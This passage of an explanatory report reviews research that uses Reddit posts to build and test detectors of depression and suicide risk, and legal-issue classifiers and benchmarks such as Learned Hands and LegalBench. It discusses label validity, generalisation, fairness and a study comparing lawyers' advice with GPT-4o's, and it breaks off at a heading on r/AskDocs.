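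A more expensive method is to pay people to read the posts and judge the risk of suicide. For the University of Maryland's suicidality dataset, experts and crowdworkers rated users of r/SuicideWatch and similar forums on four levels, from no risk to high risk (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026, *Beyond Accuracy*). CLPsych, an annual workshop on language technology and clinical psychology, used the data for its 2019 competition. In the part of the data used in *Beyond Accuracy*, most people contributed only a few posts, so a classifier has to judge what they wrote in distress, without the long history of everyday posts that SMHD provides. The raters judged risk from the text alone, so the labels record how much risk a reader saw, not whether the writer later attempted suicide. The 2026 CLPsych competition instead asked participants to trace how a person's mental state changes over a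 series of posts.

Raters can also label posts by what a moderator should do. ReachOut, an Australian support forum for young people, has a dataset of 1,227 posts rated with four labels: green for no action, then amber, red and crisis. Yates and colleagues trained models on it for the CLPsych competitions. Their best model averaged an F1 of 0.50 across the amber, red and crisis labels in the 2016 test, and 0.37 in 2017. Crisis posts rose from 0.4% of the 2016 test to 11% of the 2017 test, but one version of the model applied the crisis label to only four posts. The posts that most need a quick answer are rare in the training data, so classifiers have few examples to learn from.

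### Raising the alarm early

A detector that needs a user's whole posting history may recognise the illness years late. eRisk, an annual competition, tests how soon a system can flag a user at risk. It began with depression in 2017 and later added self-harm, anorexia and gambling. CLEF, the European evaluation campaign that hosts eRisk, says it has also added symptoms of ADHD.

In the depression task described in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025), a server releases each user's discussions one at a time, in the order they happened. Since 2025 it has released whole threads, including other people's comments, because a bland reply can mean something different when it answers a plea for help. After each thread, the system being tested either raises an alarm, which is final, or waits. The 2025 test had 102 depressed users and 807 controls.

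The scoring rule, ERDE50, gives each user a cost and averages the costs, so lower is better. A depressed user whom the system misses costs 1, and a false alarm costs 0.1296. A correct alarm after k threads costs

1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − 50))

The penalty for lateness is practically zero at the 8th thread, 0.007 at the 45th, 0.5 at the 50th and 0.993 at the 55th. It therefore works almost like a deadline at 50 threads, and a system gains almost nothing by raising a correct alarm at the 5th thread instead of the 40th. About eight false alarms are penalised as heavily as one missed user. On the 2025 users, a program that never raised an alarm would score 0.112 and one that flagged everybody at once would score 0.115, so a useful system has to score well below both.

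In 2026, the test had 523 users (Chiu, 2026, *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*). The best team reached an F1 of 0.83 and a cost of 0.05, and half of its correct alarms came by the 9th thread. Chiu's own system reached an F1 of 0.73. It averages the numerical representations of all the user's posts so far and estimates the probability of depression. Most versions raise the alarm only after a high estimate in three rounds in a row, so that one bad day does not set it off.

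Every version of Chiu's detector flagged nine controls as depressed by the 7th thread, with estimated probabilities above 0.97. All nine had written sympathetically about depression, and some had recalled past episodes of their own. Some may have had the illness but never made the statement that the organisers required for the label. For three depressed users, the estimated probability never rose above 0.30 in hundreds of threads.

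When Chiu kept only the posts that resembled symptoms on a standard depression questionnaire, the error cost doubled. The filter made sympathetic controls look more depressed and removed ordinary posts that had revealed some users' depression. Including other people's messages in the conversation worked better, raising precision from 0.71 to 0.80 on the official test with little change in recall.

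### Learning the topic instead of the illness

Hasan and Saquer's 99.5% is for separating posts about mental illness from control posts. The illness posts came from subreddits such as r/ADHD, r/depression and r/schizophrenia, and the control posts from r/politics, r/sports, r/bicycletouring and r/confidence. A post on r/depression is usually about the writer's troubles, and a post on r/politics is about politics, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the subject. It might well miss a depressed person who asks about gears on r/bicycletouring. Even crude features separate the groups. The illness posts averaged 36 pronouns and the control posts 12, and 3% of the illness posts contained links, compared with 26% of the control posts.

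Hasan and Saquer argue that drawing controls from several unrelated subreddits prevents this. It does stop a classifier from treating mentions of bicycles as a sign of good health. But most of the control posts still differ from the illness posts in that they are not about personal distress. The classifier also scored 96% on subreddits it had not seen, but that test again compared forums such as r/BPD and r/offmychest with r/travel and r/geopolitics.

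Their human check has the same weakness. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 1,000 posts, but they were told to mark posts about hobbies, politics or sports as controls. The bipolar dataset is better designed, since some of its controls come from r/depression and r/socialanxiety. However, the researchers looked for bipolar posts in which the writer declares the diagnosis, so the word "bipolar" alone is probably enough to identify many of them.

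Deleting talk of mental health and matching controls by subreddit only partly block this shortcut. In *Context is Important in Depressive Language*, Sharma and Sirts (2024) sorted posts by 1,316 depressed users from SMHD and an equal number of controls into more than 4,000 topics. The two groups still favoured different topics. Words about mental health made up about 0.1% of the depressed users' writing and 0.02% of the controls', even though Cohan and colleagues had tried to delete them all. The emotional tone also depended on the subject. Depressed users were more positive about animals and much more negative about relationships than controls were. A classifier trained on one mix of topics could therefore make mistakes on another.

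MindSET's weaker matching leaves more room for such shortcuts. A fairer test would compare diagnosed users and controls within the same subreddits. RSDD comes closest to doing this, and its best F1 was 0.65.

Depressed users and controls who are matched on words and topics can still differ in how they use Reddit. In the 2025 eRisk data, the depressed users had been active for about 1,700 days on average and the controls for about 960. Chiu found that depressed users had also written about 2.6 times as much text at every stage. Chiu's classifier takes word count as an input, so it may partly be detecting people who write a lot.

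Ahmed and colleagues removed another giveaway by using only what people wrote before they first posted in a mental health subreddit. They followed 6,337 users found on ordinary forums such as r/AskReddit and r/Cooking, 766 of whom later posted in one of ten clinical subreddits. They scored each model by how often, given two users, it assigned the higher risk to the one who posted in a clinical subreddit sooner, so guessing scores 0.5. A model using word counts scored 0.763. A model given only how much, how often and how widely each person posted, and how many upvotes they got, scored 0.797. A more flexible model with the same kind of information scored 0.941, mainly because of the volume and rate of posting.

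That result may mean that heavy posting is a sign of distress, but people who post a lot are also more likely to post in any given subreddit, including r/ADHD. A first post there might also be a question about a son or a friend.

Topic can mislead a classifier even when every post is about suicide. Ghanadian and colleagues point out that depression, relationship problems and hopelessness are common in the suicidal posts used for training, while racism and immigration are rare. A classifier may therefore treat a break-up as enough evidence of risk and miss the risk in a post about immigration. In earlier work they had ChatGPT write posts on neglected topics, and a classifier trained on these and 30% of the Maryland data did at least as well as one trained on all the real data. Their 2026 analysis found that the added posts also made the model's internal representations of immigration, family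 problems and financial crisis more distinct, but it did not show that the model misses fewer people with those problems.

### How large language models do

A large language model can rate a post from instructions alone, without a labelled training set. In tests by Ghanadian and colleagues (2023), GPT models judged suicidality better than other general-purpose models, but worse than classifiers trained for the task. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Patil, Tao and Gedhu, 2025) tested how well six models, including versions of GPT and Claude, could place Reddit posts on a seven-level scale without training examples. Most of their mistakes were between neighbouring levels, which can still matter if a moderator uses the scale to decide whom to contact first.

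Models have more trouble with suicidal thoughts that are only implied. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, tested eight models on 1,308 such cases and found that they struggled both to notice the suicidal thoughts and to respond well. The team built the cases from psychological theory, so the result does not show how often the models would miss suicidal thoughts in real Reddit posts.

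Fine-tuning a language model does not guarantee an advantage either. R, Ahmed and O'Connor (2026), in *AI as the Interpreter for Identifying Root Causes and Emotional Themes*, trained Google's PaLM 2 and an automatically built classifier to name the main cause of a writer's distress, such as trauma or drugs. PaLM 2 agreed with the human majority on 40 of 50 new posts and the classifier on 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All these tests cover models well behind the best now available (PaLM 2 dates from 2023), so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do.

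eRisk has started to test language models as interviewers. In one of its 2026 tasks, systems chatted with 20 simulated people and estimated their scores on the BDI-II, a depression questionnaire with a maximum of 63 points. The team behind *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) used GPT-5-nano as the interviewer in one run and Google's Gemma in two others, with an average of 11.5 messages per conversation. An interviewer can ask about sleep or appetite directly and need not wait for a user to mention them, but a good score here shows only that it can recover the depression level of a simulated person.

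## Do those detectors work on people outside the dataset?

Researchers usually test a detector of mental illness on users held back from the same dataset. Those users were labeled by the same rule as the training users, so a high score may only show that the classifier has learned what the rule selects for. To measure external validity, which is whether a result holds for people and settings outside the original data, researchers need people whose mental health has been assessed another way, such as by a psychiatrist, and they are hard to recruit.

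### Three proxy labels and a group of patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. They built three Twitter datasets, each using a different proxy label from earlier studies. The first contained 861 followers of an American support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers. The second contained 412 users who had announced a schizophrenia diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read the announcements of 635 such users, along with the ten posts before and the ten after each one, and the team kept the 153 users whose announcements the psychiatrists judged genuine. Each dataset also had controls with similar numbers of posts and followers.

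The fourth dataset came from clinics and held the Facebook or Twitter archives of 88 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia and 55 volunteers whom they had screened and found healthy. The team trained one classifier on each of the three Twitter datasets and a fourth on 68 of the patients and 46 of the volunteers, then tested all four on the remaining 20 patients and 9 volunteers.

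The table gives the AUC, the chance that a classifier assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen ill person than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns follow from the team's published error rates.

| Training data | AUC within its own dataset | AUC on the 29 people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
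| Self-reporters | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-reporters checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier that scored best on its own data did worst on patients. Its AUC was 0.20, which means it usually ranked a healthy person as more likely to be ill than a patient. The psychiatrists' check improved the labels, but the classifier trained on those labels flagged 23 of the 29 people, 15 of whom were patients, and ranked people no better than chance.

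F1, the usual measure in this field, hides much of this. The three Twitter classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91, 0.76 and 0.84 within their own datasets, and 0.15, 0.61 and 0.70 on the 29 people. Most of those people were patients, so a program that declared everybody ill would have scored 0.82, higher than all three classifiers.

Ernala and colleagues concluded that the Twitter classifiers had learned how people write when they discuss schizophrenia openly, which the patients rarely did. The classifier trained on followers gave heavy weight to "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", and it flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked that using a phone in day mode made them mentally ill. It also treated swearing as a sign of health, and so missed a patient who swore a lot. The classifier trained on checked self-reports missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies.

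However, the platform changed between training and test as well as the label. The training posts came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts in the patient data came from Facebook, mostly from private accounts. The team defended mixing the two sites by showing that their vocabularies were very similar on a numerical measure. But the self-reporters' tweets were also very similar to the patients' posts (0.98 out of 1), and the classifier trained on those tweets still failed, so the measure offers little reassurance. The patient classifier also had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same study. The test included only nine healthy people, so each one changes the false alarm rate by 11 points. The drop from 0.95 to 0.20 is too large for that to explain, but the order of the three proxies is less certain.

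None of these posts came from Reddit, but the lesson applies there because researchers use the same methods. The RSDD and SMHD datasets also rely on users announcing their diagnoses. Labelling everyone who posts on r/schizophrenia as ill is much like labelling everyone who follows a support account as ill, when followers may be carers or professionals.

### From one platform or dataset to another

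Some of the loss that Ernala's team measured probably came from the change of site. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) tested depression classifiers across several social media platforms, using proxy labels for both training and testing, and found that performance dropped substantially when the platform changed. They also identified confounding factors, incidental differences between depressed users and controls that can lead researchers to overestimate how well their classifiers work.

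A newer experiment supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained language models on 35,556 posts labelled as normal, depressed, anxious or stressed. The models' AUC was about 0.98 on held-back posts from the same collection and between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments. The Reddit comments were originally labelled for emotions, and the researchers converted those labels, counting sad comments as depressed and angry ones as stressed. The output of a good depression detector should differ from many of the converted labels. The comments were also much shorter, averaging 13.5 words against 118 in the original collection.

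Training each model a little further on a few hundred labelled examples from the new platform raised the AUC by 0.22 on average. Rescaling the models' probabilities, so that a stated 70% came closer to being right 70% of the time, removed most of the error in the probabilities. It did not improve the ranking of the posts, so a detector that is only rescaled remains as poor at telling them apart.

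A detector trained on one Reddit dataset can perform worse even on another Reddit dataset, because the two can differ. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) used three Reddit datasets: RSDD, the 2018 eRisk data and TRT, which compares users of r/depression with users of r/AskReddit. They restricted what their classifier could use to keep it from relying on shortcuts such as topic.

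The team based the restriction on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire doctors use to screen for depression. Patients report how often they have had each of nine problems, such as poor sleep, tiredness or little interest in doing things. The team trained nine small classifiers, one for each symptom, on posts that contained phrases like "can't sleep". They removed posts in which the writer was denying a symptom, imagining one or describing somebody else's. A final classifier then predicted whether a user was depressed, using only the symptom classifiers' output for that user's first 400 posts. For comparison, the team trained a classifier that could use everything BERT extracted from the posts.

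These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, unrestricted | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 82 | 77 |
| TRT | RSDD | 22 | 31 |
| TRT | eRisk | 15 | 31 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 53 | 49 |
| RSDD | TRT | 47 | 52 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 44 | 46 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 71 | 55 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 36 | 39 |
| eRisk | TRT | 50 | 56 |

The unrestricted classifier scored higher whenever the training and test users came from the same dataset, but the symptom classifier did better in all six transfers between datasets, though one of the differences was not statistically significant. The clearest example is BERT trained on TRT, which scored 82 on that dataset but was nearly useless on the other two. A much cruder program that counted symptom phrases and flagged anyone above a threshold scored 35 on RSDD and 38 on eRisk, well ahead of BERT.

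The restriction also lets a clinician see which posts led to a decision. For one depressed user, the symptom classifier relied on posts about low self-esteem and no longer enjoying anything. BERT relied on posts about a dull social life and fear of life after college, topics that many people without depression might also write about.

The remedy is only partial, though. Transferred F1 never rose above 56, and the symptom classifiers make mistakes, such as treating "I completely lost my interest in him" as a symptom. Filtering by symptoms can also discard useful evidence, as it did in Chiu's eRisk system. More importantly, all three datasets have proxy labels, so the experiment shows better transfer between groups of Reddit users but doesn't show better transfer to patients. Nguyen and colleagues expect their models to fail on other kinds of text, such as clinical notes. They also cite an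 earlier model that was trained on clinical interviews and transferred badly to social media.

### How long a diagnosis remains true

A self-report describes one moment, but researchers often use it to label everything the user has written. RSDD, for example, covers about a decade of posts. Depression often comes in episodes, and treatment can end one, so some posts labeled "depressed" were written when the user was well.

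Harrigian and Dredze's *Then and Now* (2022) followed up Twitter users who had disclosed a depression diagnosis and whose tweets the CLPsych workshop had used in its 2015 competition. For each user in each of three periods, one of the researchers read up to 30 of the tweets that most raised a classifier's estimate of depression, looking for symptoms listed in the DSM-5. Between 2012 and 2015, 76% of these users showed some evidence of depression, compared with about 45% between 2015 and 2018 and 39% between 2018 and 2021.

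These figures are rough, because a doctoral student in computer science judged the tweets and two other annotators agreed with those judgments only moderately. Thirty tweets can easily contain no sign of an illness, and someone whose tweets show no evidence of depression has not necessarily recovered. Still, the decline is large enough to make new posts from old self-reporters a doubtful way to update a dataset. The student also found strong evidence of depression in 3 of the 83 controls whose early tweets they read.

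Strangely, the classifiers performed about as well in the later periods, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.68 across the three. If the signs of depression nearly halved while the scores stayed about the same, the classifiers were probably using something more lasting than depression. Harrigian and Dredze found a few possibilities. People who had disclosed a diagnosis were unusually willing to discuss sex, drugs and family quarrels in public, which may reflect a general openness about their lives. Their group also included unusually many fan accounts for Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, while the controls posted an unusual number of daily horoscopes. The researchers had filtered out such tweets before training, but they could remove only the patterns they had noticed.

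They recommend recording the date of each diagnosis and any other conditions the user mentions, and matching controls on personality and interests as well as age and gender. Reddit researchers could record the dates fairly easily, since many self-reports include one.

### Gender and race

A classifier with a respectable average score can still work badly for some groups. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, checked for this in two Twitter datasets of controls and users who reported having depression. The smaller, from CLPsych, had 950 users, and the larger, which overlapped with it, had 2,800. Men and Hispanic people were underrepresented in both, and the smaller one's training set had no Hispanic men. The minority groups were so small that the team combined Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one category, people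 of colour.

On the smaller dataset, F1 was 0.77 for white women and 0.41 for women of colour. On the larger one, women of colour had the highest score of any group (0.91) and men of colour had the lowest (0.45, against 0.83 for white men). The disadvantaged group changed from one dataset to the next, so the exact figures must depend on a few people. The race and gender labels were also guesses by other classifiers, which used the users' tweets and were right about 82% or 83% of the time in tests. The team kept only guesses made with more than 95% confidence. The evidence is good enough to show that a gap can be very large, but not to predict which group will score worse in a new dataset.

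When the team trained on equal numbers from each of the four groups, the measured gap narrowed, but mostly because scores fell for the groups other than men of colour. F1 for white women fell from 0.84 to 0.69, while for men of colour it rose only from 0.45 to 0.48. Adjusting the groups to match American estimates of who has depression raised the score for men of colour to about 0.55, but again lowered the others' scores.

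Part of the difficulty may be that depression affects people's writing differently. Heavy use of "I" and "we" is one of the best-known differences between depressed users and controls, but in the smaller Twitter dataset, Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of colour. A classifier that relies on these pronouns would miss depressed people of colour, however many white users it was trained on. Researchers can repeat this kind of check on Reddit only if they know or can guess who the users are.

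### What a score means when few people are ill

Even a detector that transferred perfectly would give many false alarms in ordinary use, because most people are not ill. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of ill people (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly leaves 90% of healthy people unflagged (its specificity). In a balanced test with 1,000 people in each group, it flags 800 ill people and 100 healthy ones, so its precision is 800 / 900, or 89%.

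Now let the same classifier loose on 10,000 people of whom 5% are ill. It flags 400 of the 500 ill people. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 healthy ones, and precision falls to 400 / 1,350, or about 30%. The general formula is

precision = s · p / (s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of people who are ill. With s at 0.8 and c at 0.9, the results for 10,000 people are:

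| Share who are ill | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |

Precision or F1 scores measured on a balanced dataset, as in the MindSET paper, correspond to the first row. Aguirre and colleagues also used an even split, but warned that the real proportion of depressed people is closer to one in ten.

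To reach 80% precision where 5% of people are ill, the classifier could flag no more than about 100 of the 9,500 healthy people, a specificity of 99%. Raising sensitivity would help much less. If the classifier found every ill person but specificity stayed at 90%, precision would rise only from 30% to 34%.

A classifier with 30% precision could still be useful as a first screen, because the people it flags are six times as likely to be ill as people in general. Suppose everyone it flagged then took a questionnaire that also caught 80% of ill people and cleared 90% of healthy ones. If the two tests made independent mistakes, 77% of those who tested positive on both would be ill, but only 320 of the 500 ill people would get through both stages. Whether these errors are acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. Showing somebody a helpline number by mistake does little harm, but a mistaken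 call to the police could do a lot. Moderators may also stop paying attention when two alarms in three are false.

All of this assumes that the detectors are as sensitive and specific elsewhere as they were in the laboratory. The experiments with patients and with different platforms and dates give little reason to expect that.

### What most researchers do

Clinical checks of the labels are uncommon. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 studies built on 119 datasets. Researchers had direct knowledge of users' mental health for only 16 of the datasets, and for 68 they had neither direct knowledge nor clinical help with the labels. An earlier review of several platforms by Stevie Chancellor and Munmun De Choudhury, as summarised by Di Cara and colleagues, found that 17 of 75 studies took their labels from a source outside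 the posts, such as the participants themselves, medical records or news reports of a death.

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, covers 201 studies published between 2019 and 2024 that used language models, most often BERT or related models. Of these studies, 66% used text from social media or forums, and 36% used Reddit, more than any other site. In 62% of the studies, no author had a medical affiliation, and those studies were significantly more likely to rely on social media and to concentrate on depression. Trained clinicians supplied the labels in 17 studies. Only 43 gave any demographic information about the people in their data, so in most cases readers cannot tell whether a model works equally well for men and women.

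Newer language models will not solve this by themselves. They interpret posts far better than BERT does, but testing them against self-reports still measures only how well they recognise people who self-report.

The eRisk competition has produced one dataset of Reddit users with a better measure of depression. From 2019 to 2021 it collected the entire posting histories of up to 90 people who agreed to fill in a questionnaire based on the Beck Depression Inventory, and asked competitors to predict each person's answers from the posts. The questionnaire asked about symptoms directly, so nobody had to infer illness from what people had announced. But 90 people is a small sample, and Bleuze and colleagues doubt that clinicians would accept a self-administered questionnaire as proof of a diagnosis.

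The same review found no study that rigorously tested its system in a realistic clinical setting, and the reviewers knew of no system in routine use. The developers disagree about how ready their systems are. One team in the review warned against using its model to label anybody's mental state in practice. Another team, whose model detects trauma after childbirth from written accounts of the birth, thought its model could fit smoothly into routine obstetric care.

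## What have legal and medical questions from Reddit been used to build and test?

r/legaladvice and r/AskDocs attract researchers who want expert labels, or expert answers to compare with a machine's, because lawyers and doctors can check the advice. A lawyer can say whether a landlord has kept a deposit for too long, and a doctor can assess advice about a lump under the skin, but nobody has that kind of authority over a quarrel between flatmates. Researchers have mostly used the legal questions to teach software to recognise legal problems, while most of the medical work has put the questions to chatbots and asked people to compare the replies with a doctor's.

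### A game for sorting legal problems

A tenant whose heating failed in November may not know that this is a legal problem, what a lawyer would call it, or which local service deals with it. Legal aid staff usually work this out at intake. They listen to the person's story, decide which areas of law it involves, and direct them to a service, a form or a court procedure.

Learned Hands is an online game meant to teach software the same skill. According to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Learned Hands*, the lab started it in autumn 2018 with the Legal Innovation and Technology Lab at Suffolk University in Boston and support from the Pew Charitable Trusts. The labs needed thousands of problems in the words of people who were not lawyers, and LexBlog reported that the moderators of r/legaladvice agreed to share about 75,000 questions. Suffolk University's *Addressing Justice Gap Through Artificial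 Intelligence* (2018) gave roughly that many labelled questions as the goal, so that legal help websites could direct their visitors better.

A player reads a post and chooses yes, no or skip to indicate whether a particular legal issue seems to be present. Once enough players have voted consistently, the game finalises the label as present or absent. The sixteen main categories include housing, employment, crime, immigration, benefits and traffic, with narrower categories below them. A post can have several labels. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a landlord who threatens to evict a tenant because the police came to the home over domestic violence, which is both a housing issue and a family issue.

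This rule has an advantage over using a subreddit's name as the label, because a "no" in Learned Hands means that several people looked for the issue and did not see it. However, posts on which players keep disagreeing get no label, so the finished data probably contain too few hard cases. The players' expertise is also uncertain. Stanford invited lawyers, law students and other legal professionals, and offered them credit for pro bono (unpaid public service) work, but LexBlog's reviewer found that anyone could register and play without legal training.

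Suffolk's lab used the labels to help train Spot, a classifier that takes a layperson's description of a situation and returns a list of likely legal issues. The Stanford lab imagined using such classifiers in legal aid groups' case-management systems, in live chats and on social media. It also planned to put the same codes on the help pages of courts and charities, so that a program could match a person's story with a page about that problem. A model trained on Reddit learns the phrasing and problems of Reddit users. The lab saw this as the data's main weakness and wanted to add chats from law libraries and emails to legal aid offices.

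### The game becomes a benchmark

Guha and colleagues built LegalBench from 162 tasks that legal professionals had designed or chosen. Sixteen of these tasks come from Learned Hands, one for each main category. In each task, the model reads a post and decides whether the category applies. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,109 items across these sixteen tasks. The same post can appear in several tasks, so there may be fewer separate posts than items.

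Chen and colleagues also ran recent models on all of LegalBench. They work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, and Thomson is the company's own model, so they had an interest in the result. The table shows some of their scores (in per cent) alongside scores on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests models as agents on legal assignments.

| Model | LegalBench | Harvey's agent benchmark |
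|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 83.1 | 34.2 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.8 | 83.1 |

Gemma, a small model, scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on LegalBench but less than half as high on the agent benchmark. LegalBench's average is therefore now a poor guide to which model can carry out a piece of legal work, though it still shows that even small models have the basic skills. In the forum tasks, as in any test labelled by vote, a model that reads a post correctly loses the point if the players labelled it wrongly, which limits how high an accurate model can score.

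Researchers still use legal questions from Reddit. *KDASO*, a November 2026 paper on getting language models to judge liability, includes the Learned Hands tasks and attributes their difficulty to the ambiguous, everyday language of the posts.

### What an issue label leaves out

American law schools teach students to analyse a case in four steps: find the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. LegalBench sorts its tasks in a similar way and puts the Learned Hands tasks under the first step.

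A model that labels legal posts correctly could still give wrong advice, because the law varies by state. Suppose a tenant moved out 18 days ago and the landlord still has the deposit. The correct label is "housing" in every state, but the correct advice depends on the deadline for accounting for the deposit. In New York the deadline is 14 days, so the landlord is late. In California it is 21 days and in Texas it is 30, so the landlord still has time.

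The Learned Hands labels can support the claim that a model will send people to the right kind of help. This is useful because a person who calls the wrong office may give up. The labels also go out of date slowly, because a question about a deposit is still a housing question after a legislature changes the deadline for returning deposits. But they do not show whether an answer is correct in any jurisdiction, and most of LegalBench's other tasks lean towards American law. To test advice, researchers would have to record where each person lived and when they asked, and have a lawyer from that place write or check the answer.

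### Learning how people who are not lawyers write

The flair already attached to posts on r/legaladvice is a cheaper source of labels. In *Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation*, Li, Bhambhoria and Zhu (2022) took about 99,000 posts from the Pushshift archive, kept the eleven most common flairs that were not country names, and trained models to predict a post's flair from its title and text. Because legal labels are usually expensive, they tested how well a model could do with very few, training on as few as 32 posts.

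Researchers compared four ways of preparing a model. The first fine-tuned plain RoBERTa on labelled posts. The second used LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on formal legal documents. The third gave RoBERTa extra pretraining on unlabelled forum posts, in which it learned to guess hidden words. The fourth used the same pretraining but kept RoBERTa's own weights fixed and trained only a "prefix", a small set of added numbers that influences every layer of the model. The prefix is about 0.1% of the model's size, so it takes much less storage than another copy of the model.

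The scores are macro F1 percentages. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the eleven flairs, so a rare flair counts as much as a common one.

| Labelled posts | RoBERTa | LEGAL-BERT | RoBERTa with forum pretraining | Forum-trained prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 44.8 | 36.1 | 31.8 | 41.9 |
| 64 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| 128 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| 256 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 75.8 | 72.0 |

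On the Reddit posts, LEGAL-BERT scored lower than plain RoBERTa at every training-set size. Li and colleagues attributed this to its pretraining on legal text, which contained almost no slang or casual phrasing. On Law Stack Exchange, where questions are more formal and hypothetical, LEGAL-BERT did better than plain RoBERTa with 32 or 64 examples, but not with 128. Small differences on either forum mean little, because the team ran each experiment only five times, with different random samples, and the results could vary widely. With 32 posts, the scores for forum pretraining had a standard deviation of 16 points.

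They also checked whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, which matters if a website will pass doubtful cases to a human. With 256 labelled posts, LEGAL-BERT's confidence differed from its accuracy on the Reddit questions by an average of 45 percentage points, compared with 13 for the forum-trained prefix.

The forum makes up a much smaller part of *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022), a 256-gigabyte collection of legal text for pretraining. The collection draws on 35 sources, chiefly court opinions, court filings and contracts. It includes about 147,000 documents from r/legaladvice and its companion for hypothetical questions, r/legaladviceofftopic. These contain some 54 million words, less than 0.2% of the total.

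They were interested in how to keep private and offensive material out of training data. They argued that lawyers had long worked on this problem and that each source came with its own filter. American federal courts, for instance, require lawyers to remove social security numbers and the names of minors from filings. For Reddit, the filter was the moderators' ban on identifying information. This safeguard is weaker because volunteers enforce it after a post has gone up, and no court enforces it. Guha and colleagues relied on the same moderators when they wrote that the posts in Learned Hands contain no personal identifying information.

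Henderson and colleagues trained a large version of BERT on a sample of about 30 gigabytes. The sample was drawn evenly from the sources, so it probably included all of the small Reddit portion. The model scored 75.0 on a test about the holdings of court cases, against 71.3 for an ordinary BERT of the same size and 78.5 for one trained only on case law. A test on court opinions is the wrong place to look for any benefit from Reddit, which Li's results suggest might appear in understanding questions from the public.

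### Lawyers against a chatbot

For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues worked with legal professionals to write 18 short questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real posts from r/LegalAdviceUK. Three specialist lawyers answered them in a paragraph each, and so did GPT-4o. Some of the lawyers' answers began by restating the facts, and the researchers cut those openings.

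In the first experiment, 100 people in the UK each read the 18 questions, nine with a lawyer's answer and nine with GPT-4o's. They rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. Half of them knew who had written each answer. Those who did not know gave GPT-4o an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. Those who knew gave them 7.42 and 7.30, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 78 new people, none of whom knew the source, also rated GPT-4o higher, at 7.08 to the lawyers' 6.82.

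In the third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or a machine had written each answer. Given one answer from each, they would have ranked the lawyer's as more likely to be a lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People could therefore tell the two apart slightly better than chance, but they still preferred the machine's answers when they weren't told who wrote them.

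The researchers don't know why. GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, and scored as harder to read. The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken difficulty for quality. The lawyers also hedged more. Lawyers can lose their licence or face a negligence claim for bad advice, and they usually set out both sides.

Nobody in the study checked whether the advice was right, and this matters in one of the published examples. A person building a metal fence wrote that the council had refused planning permission and was insisting on plain timber. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or lies in a conservation area or national park. GPT-4o's answer treated the refusal as proof that the fence broke the rules and advised the person to comply.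 It cited section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act, which is about agreements between developers and councils. Someone who followed GPT-4o's advice would probably take down a fence that, if the lawyer was right, they might have been able to keep.

Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was artificial on both sides. Lawyers seldom advise a client in one paragraph, and each field of law had only one lawyer, so one person's dull writing could have lowered the score for a whole field. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of 2026. The finding that confidence in legal advice doesn't indicate its accuracy should still hold for newer models. Laypeople's ratings can show which advice they are likely to follow, so errors in the answers they prefer are more dangerous.

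### Doctors on r/AskDocs against ChatGPT

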